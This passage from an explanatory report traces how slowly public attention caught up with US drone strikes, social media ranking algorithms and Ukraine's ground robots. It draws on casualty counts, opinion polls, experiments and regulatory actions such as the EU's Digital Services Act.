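Demand from other journalists for independent casualty figures jumped after the "kill list" articles. *The New York Times* had reported that the administration counted every man of fighting age in a strike zone as a militant unless evidence after his death showed otherwise, which helped explain why official civilian death counts were so low. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone revelations raise profile of Bureau data* describes how, in the following weeks, British outlets such as Channel 4 News and *The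 Guardian* began covering individual strikes that usually only local media had reported. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Michael Massing used the Bureau's figures to argue that *The New York Times* should have tested the claim that few civilians were dying.

The Bureau had been publishing data for about a year when leaks and a speech put drones at the top of the news. Because that data was already available, journalists who wanted to challenge the official account in June 2012 could do so the same day.

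In 2019 the Bureau handed its monitoring of Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia to Airwars, another London non-profit, which spent nine months reviewing the Somali records. The review found 204 American air strikes and ground raids since 2007 that the military had acknowledged. That was 40% more than the Bureau's estimate, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars drew partly on documents that journalists had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

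### What Americans thought of the strikes

According to the political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in Good Authority, the first polls on drone strikes date from 2011. The campaign in Pakistan had already peaked by then. The polls found that Americans mostly approved. In figures collected by Alfano and colleagues, support ranged from 83%, in a 2012 *Washington Post* and ABC News poll, to 48%, in a 2013 poll with 19% opposed. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found 58% in favour, with majorities among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

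Kreps suspected that the wording of the questions produced some of this approval. They typically described the targets as "suspected terrorists" or "high-level" ones, which assumes that the missiles hit the right people. In an experiment, Kreps randomly assigned people to different wordings. About 52% supported strikes when the question raised no doubts. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when the question mentioned possible harm to civilians or uncertainty about whether the targets were fighters. Mentioning doubts about the strikes' legality made no clear difference.

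The public did approve of the strikes, but that approval depended on a mistaken impression of them that newspapers did little to correct. Approval also kept the issue's salience low. In Wlezien's model, people don't name something as a problem when they believe they are getting roughly what they want.

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) examine whether using drones makes Americans more willing to support military action. Deaths among a country's own soldiers reliably reduce support for a war, and a drone has no pilot aboard who could be killed. Drones can also watch a target for hours before firing, which should spare some civilians. Earlier weapons usually forced a choice between these advantages, since pilots could aim better by flying low but were safer flying high. Walsh and Schulzke argue that because drones offer both, they make it politically easier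 to start or continue a conflict. In survey experiments, they found "important but nuanced effects" on support for force, a more modest result than the strongest warnings about drones would suggest.

Drone campaigns also draw less attention because they produce no soldiers' funerals, which are news in the soldiers' home towns, and no captured pilots, who can dominate the news for weeks. Most of the other events that could attract attention happen in places American reporters seldom reach.

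### The 2013 filibuster and the reporting rules

On 6 March 2013 Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, spoke for nearly 13 hours to delay a vote on making Brennan director of the CIA. Paul wanted the administration to state that the president could not use a drone to kill an American not engaged in combat on American soil. The attorney general, Eric Holder, agreed in a letter the next day that the president had no such authority. The Senate confirmed Brennan that afternoon by 63 votes to 34.

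The speech made drones a leading political story for several days and won Paul the assurance he had asked for, but it did nothing for people in Pakistan or Yemen. Public support for strikes similarly depended on the target's citizenship and location. In a Gallup poll that month, 65% supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists in other countries, 41% supported them if the suspects were American citizens living abroad, and 13% if they were citizens inside the United States.

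In April a Senate subcommittee held the chamber's first public hearing on targeted killing, but the administration sent no witness. In May Obama gave a speech defending the programme and announced tighter rules. Outside war zones, a strike would require "near certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. The filibuster probably deserves only a little of the credit, because the White House had been drafting the rules since 2012 and strikes in Pakistan had been falling since 2010.

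The government took another three years to publish official totals. On 1 July 2016 the director of national intelligence announced that the United States had carried out 473 strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" from 2009 to 2015, killing between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau's estimate of civilian deaths for the same period was 380 to 801. Nobody outside the government could reconcile the two ranges, because the official release combined all years and countries.

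Until then, classification had given officials an advantage in the debate. They could say that civilian deaths were rare without producing a figure, while critics had only outside estimates, which officials could dismiss as unreliable. Members of Congress who had seen the secret numbers could not quote them in public.

Obama also signed an executive order requiring the government to publish new totals every year. For 2016, it reported 53 strikes and one civilian death. The Trump administration missed the deadline for the 2017 totals and revoked the requirement in March 2019. It pointed out that a separate law already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties, but that law did not cover the CIA.

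In 2017 Trump exempted Somalia and parts of Yemen from Obama's rules on strikes by declaring them areas of active hostilities, so strikes there no longer needed White House approval. Joe Biden centralised approval again, and Trump's second administration returned it to commanders. Unlike the agencies and programmes Downs had in mind, the drone rules did not long outlast public interest in them, because they rested on presidential orders that a new president could cancel without asking Congress.

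### Strikes before elections

Alfano and colleagues present evidence that officials under Obama sometimes wanted the strikes to be noticed, although everything described so far suggests that officials preferred them to go unnoticed.

Researchers recorded whether at least one American drone strike occurred in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia or Yemen in each week from 2009 to 2016. They compared the five weeks up to and including each presidential or mid-term election with all other weeks, adjusting for the time of year, the economy and terrorist attacks in those countries. A strike occurred in 76% of weeks overall, and the chance was 35 percentage points higher before elections. Those figures add up to more than 100%, which can happen with the simple linear method they used, so the exact size of the effect shouldn't be taken literally. Leaving out Afghanistan, where the United States was openly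 at war, barely changes the estimate. There was no clear effect during Trump's first term.

The weather provides the best evidence that this was no coincidence, because cloud makes drone strikes harder. According to leaked military documents, the military had 60 days to carry out a strike after the president approved it. If Obama approved unusually many strikes in October, a cloudy October should have delayed some of them until after the November election, and the data show this delay. In the weeks before elections, cloud over three of the countries also made a strike in the fourth more likely, though it made no difference at other times of year.

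Two further results suggest that publicity was part of the purpose. Air strikes by crewed aircraft, which are less popular with Americans than drone strikes, did not increase before elections, and neither did drone strikes that the United States never acknowledged. In the weeks before an election, Obama's speeches were more likely to mention drone strikes if one had occurred the week before.

Those eight years included only four elections, and timing alone can't prove a motive. Still, the finding fits the leaks about Baitullah Mehsud's death. Officials seem to have wanted attention for successful strikes and silence about the rest, and secrecy let them choose which ones to disclose. The increase before elections was in strikes that killed few people and, as far as the Bureau could tell, no civilians.

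### Somalia in 2025 and 2026

The campaign has since grown again in Somalia. Sampson (2026) reported in *Army Times* that Africa Command, the American military headquarters for the continent, counted 18 strikes in the country in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 124 in 2025. The previous annual record was 63, in 2019.

The command had acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026 by 3 December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing Campaign* (DeCamp, 2026). New America, a Washington think tank that also includes credible reports of unacknowledged strikes, had counted at least 112. At that pace, 2026 will end with slightly fewer strikes than 2025, so the number rose in one jump and then levelled off.

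Much of the increase came from an offensive against the Somali branch of Islamic State in Puntland, a north-eastern region. The Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* counts 132 strikes in 2025, at least 77 of them against that group. It also notes that local commanders can now authorise strikes themselves.

These are counts of air strikes, and nobody outside the military can say how many involved drones. A typical Africa Command release, *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026), gives a date and a rough location but states that details about "units and assets" will not be released. New America's charts combine drone strikes, other air strikes and ground raids. Alfano and colleagues report only 13 drone strikes in Somalia during Trump's entire first term, compared with 63 air strikes in 2019 alone.

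The word "strike" can also cover attacks of very different sizes. On 1 February 2025, 16 fighter jets from an aircraft carrier dropped about 125,000 pounds of bombs on Islamic State positions in northern Somalia. Africa Command counted this as one strike, according to New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025).

U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) released less information as the number of strikes rose. For over a month in early 2025, several of its releases omitted the number of strikes, and New America had to ask for it. That April, the command still provided death tolls on request, which totaled about 76 people in 14 strikes (New America, *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes*, 2025). Later that year, it stopped giving casualty estimates. Oladipo (2026) reported in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the command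 called the pause temporary, but that it was still in force ten months later.

Drone strikes by other countries make the record less clear. The Long War Journal attributes at least 19 strikes in Puntland in 2025 to the United Arab Emirates. In late 2026 *The Guardian* reported that undeclared Emirati strikes, flown from a base shared with American forces, had apparently killed civilians, including two men gathering frankincense. DeCamp summarises the investigation in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. allAfrica's *Des frappes de drone «fantômes» dans les montagnes Golis, les Émirats soupçonnés* (2026) calls these "ghost" strikes because no government claims them and no official list includes them.

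American outlets have covered the campaign in Somalia, so DeCamp's claim that American media ignore it is not literally true. DeCamp writes for Antiwar.com, a site that campaigns against American wars. *The Atlantic* discussed the strikes in December 2025 and cited New America's data, according to New America's *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like* (2025). Fox News covered them in January 2026, though Bussey's article, *US launches wave of strikes in Somalia targeting ISIS, al-Shabab terror threats* (2026), mostly relays official statements. *Semafor* published Oladipo's analysis in February. Task & Purpose (2026), which covers the military, reported that the strikes paused for over a month and then resumed.

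A weaker version of the complaint may well be right, because some of this coverage repeats press releases, some appears in outlets with specialist readers, and investigations of particular strikes are slower and rarer. On 15 November 2025, explosions hit the town of Jamaame in southern Somalia. Airwars (2026) lists at least 21 people reported killed, including several children, but its sources disagree about whether American aircraft or forces on the ground were responsible. The British newspaper The Guardian (2026) published a long investigation seven months after the explosions.

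Nobody seems to have published a count of articles on Somalia like the one McKelvey made for 2009 to 2012. Searching the same five publications for 2025 and 2026 would show whether 124 strikes in a year now get less coverage than 128 did in 2010.

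## Recommender systems on social media

Unlike the drone strikes, recommender systems produce results that their users see every day. Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts on a user's home page, had 864 million daily users by September 2014. Yet Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, found that 25 of the 40 American users they interviewed did not know that software was leaving out some of their friends' posts.

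Facebook had around 10 million users when it launched News Feed in September 2006, and its audience doubled about every 15 months over the next eight years. Twitter, now X, showed posts mostly in chronological order until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok users spend almost all their time in a feed that hardly depends on whom they follow.

### How ranking works

Most large platforms rank posts in much the same way, which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023):

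1. The system gathers candidates, the posts it could show this user now. X takes some from accounts the user follows and finds others across the whole platform, according to X's description of its code.
2. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, reshare it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each of these chances by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
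4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, after some filtering and adjustment.

The score of a post is therefore

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted chance of one reaction and each w is its weight.

Companies want to know whether a post will keep someone on the platform for years, but they can't measure that for a single post, so they rely on reactions they can measure within seconds, such as likes and replies. The choice of reaction matters a good deal. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails.

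Suppose a small platform counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 5. It has three posts to show one user.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| A recipe | 20% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A quarrel about local politics | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

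The holiday photo starts at the top, with a score of 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.35. When the company raises the weight of a reply to 15, the quarrel scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 = 0.65 and the order reverses. The user's friends, tastes and screen layout have not changed. If the feed is long, the user may never scroll as far as the photo. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The user could easily conclude that the neighbours have become more quarrelsome, or that the friend has stopped posting.

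The weights that platforms use to rank posts change often. In March 2023, Twitter became the first major social network to publish its weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan explains that Twitter published them separately from its code because it adjusts them too often to keep them there. Twitter had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. For privacy reasons, it withheld the trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders could not work out why a particular post had reached a particular person.

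X released newer code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Most platforms disclose less, but a user would have to read a software repository to benefit from these releases.

### A visible launch and invisible changes

When Facebook launched News Feed on 5 September 2006, by contrast, hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest group on the site within days. The feature showed them a running list of what their friends had been doing, including who had ended a relationship. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, apologised that same week and added privacy controls.

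The protesters were angry that Facebook was broadcasting their activities, and ranking had little to do with it. But they could organise quickly because everybody's page had changed in the same way on the same day. When the ranking weights change, users have no such date to organise around. Each person's feed is already different, so two friends who compare screens can't tell whether a difference comes from the new weights or from their own habits.

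People object to ranking when they notice it. In February 2016, reports that Twitter was about to rank its feed set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Instagram later rolled back some changes after an outcry over its shift towards recommended posts. In both cases, users either had advance warning or could easily see that their feed had changed.

Eslami and colleagues studied how people react when they learn that Facebook ranks the posts in their feed. They asked 40 participants from in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. The 25 who were unaware of the ranking said that it would, and that if they missed it, they must have scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with every post by their friends and one with only the posts Facebook had chosen to show.

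Participants who hadn't known that Facebook filtered their feeds were surprised and angry at first, most of all when the missing posts came from close friends or family. Some had assumed that those friends were deliberately excluding them. But most participants were satisfied with their feeds by the end of the session, and their satisfaction had mostly stayed the same two to six months later. This suggests that wider awareness of the filtering might not have produced a lasting protest. The sample was small and about half of it came from the University of Illinois, so 62.5% is a poor estimate of the share of all Facebook users who were unaware of the filtering.

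Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* (2018) reported a larger survey, in which 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Only 38% of users aged 50 and over said they had a good understanding, compared with 59% of those under 30. Just 14% of users overall thought ordinary users had a lot of control over the feed. Pew asked about understanding, whereas Eslami and colleagues tested whether people knew of the ranking at all, so the figures don't show whether awareness rose between the two studies.

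In a more recent experiment, run on X in the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 people install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Afterwards, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience. That figure includes control groups whose feeds the extension did not change, but many of those who did report an effect guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

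### What each burst of attention was about

Social media companies have been in the news almost continuously for a decade, but attention to how they rank content is harder to find.

The closest early case of public scrutiny came in June 2014, when researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published a study of "emotional contagion". For one week in 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the cheerful or gloomy posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, whose own posts then became very slightly gloomier or more cheerful, respectively. The study showed that the company could alter the feed without anyone noticing. But most of the anger was about Facebook experimenting on people without their consent, which was easier to condemn than the ordinary ranking of posts that went on before and after the experiment.

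In May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported a former worker's claim that Facebook's human editors suppressed conservative stories in its "trending" section. *When do we care about political neutrality?* recounts that Facebook denied the bias but promised to reduce the role of human judgment in the section, so the scandal led to more automation. After that year's presidential election, concern also grew about echo chambers, in which people see mostly views they already hold. This concern was at least partly about how platforms rank content.

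The much bigger Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018 was about personal data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained information on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Congress questioned Zuckerberg for two days that April. On the day in September that Pew released its survey, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, was preparing to testify to a Senate committee about disinformation. *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018) covered the survey and the hearing together, but the hearing was not about how the feed worked.

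Ranking itself became a major subject only in autumn 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. The documents described a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares, in the name of "meaningful social interactions", and employees' warnings that it rewarded outrage. Facebook had also been counting an "angry" reaction as worth five likes. The public now had a real case of the toy example above. A discussion guide to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* suggests starting with a leaked document entitled "Is Ranking Good?" In Washington, though, much of the interest was in leaked research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

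The American trials over addictive design, which began in Los Angeles in early 2026, also focused on young people. American law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers have targeted features the companies built, including ranking, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

The length of the attention lag depends on which of these episodes counts. Facebook passed 100 million users in August 2008. The emotional-contagion row came about six years later but was brief and mostly about consent. The argument over echo chambers began after eight years, and the leaked documents came after thirteen. If the lag ends only with months of discussion about how companies set the ranking, thirteen years is the best estimate. That is much longer than the lag for algorithmic trading or drone strikes, although recommender systems were the only one of the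 three that ordinary people used.

Attention to social media returned repeatedly, shifting from privacy to disinformation to children, rather than rising once and fading as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. Each return made a law on social media more likely, but not necessarily one governing how platforms rank content.

### Why the effects took so long to measure

The leaked documents mattered partly because outsiders had little evidence of their own. To find out how ranking affects people, researchers need to show similar people differently ranked feeds and compare the outcomes. For years only the platforms could run such experiments or record what each user saw, much as AI companies now hold most of the telemetry on AI agents.

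Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of academics run experiments on consenting users around the 2020 presidential election. The first results appeared in July 2023, nearly 17 years after the launch of News Feed.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced participants' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. Participants spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less abuse on Facebook. Their political knowledge, political attitudes and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one) did not measurably change.

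*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) tested the echo-chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. The experiment reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

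*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the other studies. In one experiment, removing reshared posts reduced the amount of political news people saw but did not reduce polarisation. In another, some users deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports no change in their political attitudes in its summary, *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*.

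These studies are careful, and Meta had no power to block their publication, but they still depended on Meta in important ways. Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed as its observer, called the work rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda". Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, later pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims of election fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

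Guess and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was probably more reliable than usual. That weakens their finding about untrustworthy sources more than their finding about attitudes. It also shows how hard ranking is to study, since the public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of those changes or what each one did.

An experiment that changes one person's feed for a few months can't remove all of ranking's influence, because the person's friends still have ranked feeds and pass on what they find there. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that years of recommendations may have shaped whom people follow, and a temporary change in ranking doesn't undo that. Ranking may also change what people write, if politicians and journalists learn which posts do well. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification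 of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) notes that the Meta studies could not detect such an effect. Its own experiment found that tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking left readers feeling worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did.

### Experiments without the platforms' help

Researchers have since found ways to test ranking without a company's cooperation. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so in the summer of 2023 Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use one of the two, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 American users completed it.

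The results depended on which feed people started with. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

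Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while ranking was on. The ranked feed showed them more conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts and kept following them after switching back to the chronological feed. If that is right, the Meta experiments could have found no effect from turning ranking off even if turning it on had once had an effect. A long attention lag would also be more harmful, because removing the system later would not undo its effects. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed and X in 2023 was an unusual platform with a new owner.

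Piccardi and colleagues tested this more precisely with a browser extension that changed people's X feeds. It moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules further down some people's feeds, and added more of them to other people's. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that shifts of this size equal roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. They found no significant change in how much people used X, which suggests that a company could demote such posts without people using its platform much less.

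*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) took the idea much further by testing five alternative rankings with 9,386 people over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the rankings promoted posts that might appeal across party lines, and another added news from reputable outlets. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. People reported somewhat worse experiences, but their well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not detectably change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so most of what participants saw on their phones stayed the same.

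Outsiders can also measure what a feed contains without measuring its effects on anyone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 39% and political posts by 14%, compared with the same accounts' chronological feeds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) tested slanted recommendations on YouTube in three experiments and found limited effects on polarization.

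Ranking clearly changes what people see, but its measured effects on political attitudes over weeks and months are small or absent, which is less than its fiercest critics expected. The long period of low attention may therefore have done less harm than it appears to have, at least in American politics. However, most of these experiments tested adults during or near an election campaign, so they provide little evidence on whether a feed harms a depressed teenager, the question that has influenced regulators most.

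### The Digital Services Act

The European Union passed a law covering ranking systems before most of this evidence existed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, almost a year before the Facebook leak. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

Under the DSA, a platform that uses a recommender system has to describe the main factors behind it in its terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

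- They must assess every year whether their design, including their ranking, creates risks such as harm to minors, to mental health or to elections, and take steps to reduce those risks.
- They must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.
- They must give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks.

Letting users choose their feed may not achieve much by itself. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their American participants, 76% were on X's ranked feed, which was the default. Information in terms and conditions may not achieve much either, because few people read them. The duties on risk assessment and data access are more promising because they don't depend on users noticing anything.

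Researchers have gained access to platform data only slowly. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that platforms had become less transparent over the previous two years, and that the Facebook dataset they relied on had not been updated since 2022. The EU's detailed procedure for approving researchers came into force only in October 2025. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

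In July 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram breach the Digital Services Act through features that encourage addictive use, especially among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. These features include personalised recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported.

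A later case, in November, comes closest to being about ranking alone. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed shows them. A person who keeps watching videos about sadness or weight loss gets more of them. In terms of the ranking formula, the system has predicted that person's reactions correctly, and the Commission objects to the effects of those correct predictions. Its preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

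According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok disputes the findings and can respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm them. If the Commission does, the penalty could reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

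## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

Outsiders struggled to measure algorithmic trading, drone strikes and social media feeds because the organisations that ran them held most of the records. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes how many missions its ground robots complete at the front and promotes the figures as a success. Monthly missions rose from just over 2,900 in November 2025 to 31,398 in October 2026.

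### Supplies and stretchers

A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle, is typically a low platform on wheels or tracks that a soldier steers through its cameras from somewhere safer. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) explains that Ukraine needed so many because small Russian attack drones now fill the air near the front, making it almost impossible for ordinary vehicles to bring in supplies or take out the wounded. Ukraine invested heavily in robots in 2025 and 2026, and almost every brigade now has a company or battalion that runs them.

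The vast majority of missions are supply runs with ammunition, food and water. A commentary by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would have needed 10,000 trips to move as much. But the robots are slow. One made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip.

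The robots also fail often. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions four in five never reach their destination, because of Russian drones and rough ground. Crews steer them over Starlink satellite internet, with radio links and airborne relays as backups, but jamming can cut any of these. A remotely driven robot is stuck when it loses its connection, which is one reason to want robots that can drive themselves.

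### Armed robots and robots that drive themselves

In July 2026, a co-founder of Tencore, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, said that "a very small number" of its robots were in combat roles, although combat missions were increasing every month. *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the company's Termit robot can carry a remotely controlled machine gun or grenade launcher, and that soldiers sometimes fit weapons of their own choosing. Tencore learns about some of these combinations from videos. The split between supply and combat robots is therefore hard to track, because soldiers can arm supply robots after delivery without the manufacturer or the ministry announcing anything.

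The largest reported robot assault took place near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, and became news on 6 November 2026. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays detailed figures from Russian Telegram channels. According to these channels, Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 robots: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carrying explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

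The same channels said that Russian forces repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* calls it the first assault in history to use only robots, and says that people controlled the robots remotely. The assault is good evidence that armies will send machines forward without infantry, but it isn't evidence that the machines chose whom to shoot.

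The best-documented steps towards autonomy are in driving. In late November, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a robot had driven almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. It followed a route that troops had scanned beforehand, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones.

A few days later, news emerged that AI had driven ground robots along a 17-hour front-line route. Tencore, which made the robots, called it the world's first such operation and named the Achilles brigade as the unit involved. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that the company had been less certain three weeks earlier. In an interview published on 11 November, it said that its first combat mission, in the summer, was only "maybe" a world first, and it named no unit. Tencore has a commercial interest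 in being first, so the claim deserves some caution. Still, the two reports together make it likely that some Ukrainian robots now drive long routes by themselves.

### Doubling in four and a half months

The monthly figures below come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) and its earlier *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), Farrell, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, which reports figures the ministry released on 8 December. The September figure is the eleven-month total of 203,019 minus the figures for the other ten months.

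| Month | Missions | Missions per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 | about 97 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |
| September | about 28,500 | about 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

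Between January and October the monthly number multiplied by about 4.2, which gives a doubling time of

T = 9 × ln 2 / ln(31,398 / 7,511) ≈ 4.4 months

That is faster than any of the earlier cases. Drone strikes in Pakistan doubled about every eight months at their fastest, and the audience for Facebook's News Feed doubled about every 15 months.

Growth was uneven. Missions doubled about every 3.4 months between March and August, then growth slowed sharply in the autumn. November's total was only 1% above October's, or about 5% higher per day, since November is a day shorter. Bad weather, losses to Russian drones or a shortage of machines could each explain the slowdown, or robots may already have taken over most of the trips they suit. One month's data isn't enough to tell which, but it would clearly be a mistake to assume that missions will keep doubling every 4.4 months into 2027.

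Most of the early growth in ground robot missions came from units that were new to the machines. The number of units using them rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, while monthly missions per unit rose only from about 43 to 54.

### What the counts leave out

Units have a strong reason to report their missions, because each one they log in DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software, earns points that they can exchange for drones, robots and other equipment on an official online market. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, check the results, so a unit can't easily invent missions. But the ministry had also expanded the reporting of robot missions in DELTA by the spring of 2026, and some of the early rise may be missions that units had already been running but not logging.

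The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has also changed the label on its figures. In the spring it called them "combat and logistical missions", and by September "logistics and evacuation missions", but the number for January was practically the same both times. Readers can't tell whether the count includes armed missions, and the ministry's monthly totals don't separate them. The totals also combine robots that a person steers with robots that drive themselves, so the published series would not show it if half the fleet became autonomous next year.

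Farrell writes that units log each successful mission. If failures go uncounted, a month with 30,000 logged missions might have involved many more attempts, and the totals don't show how many robots were lost. Fleet size is also unclear. Tencore says it has delivered more than 4,000 robots but doesn't say over what period.

There are no public figures for how many ground robots Russia uses, and Ukrainian officials disagree about how many they have hit. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives one official tally of over 4,000 in 2026 alone and a separate General Staff count of 3,213 for the whole war up to 23 November. The tallies may define a hit differently, but on either count Russia is using ground robots in the thousands, and nobody outside its army can track their growth.

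### Publicity without a clear debate

Secrecy kept the drone campaign in Pakistan away from legislators, but it can't do the same for ground robots in Ukraine, because the Ukrainian ministry publishes charts and ranks the top five units by points earned. Official numbers on the robots have been public since early 2026.

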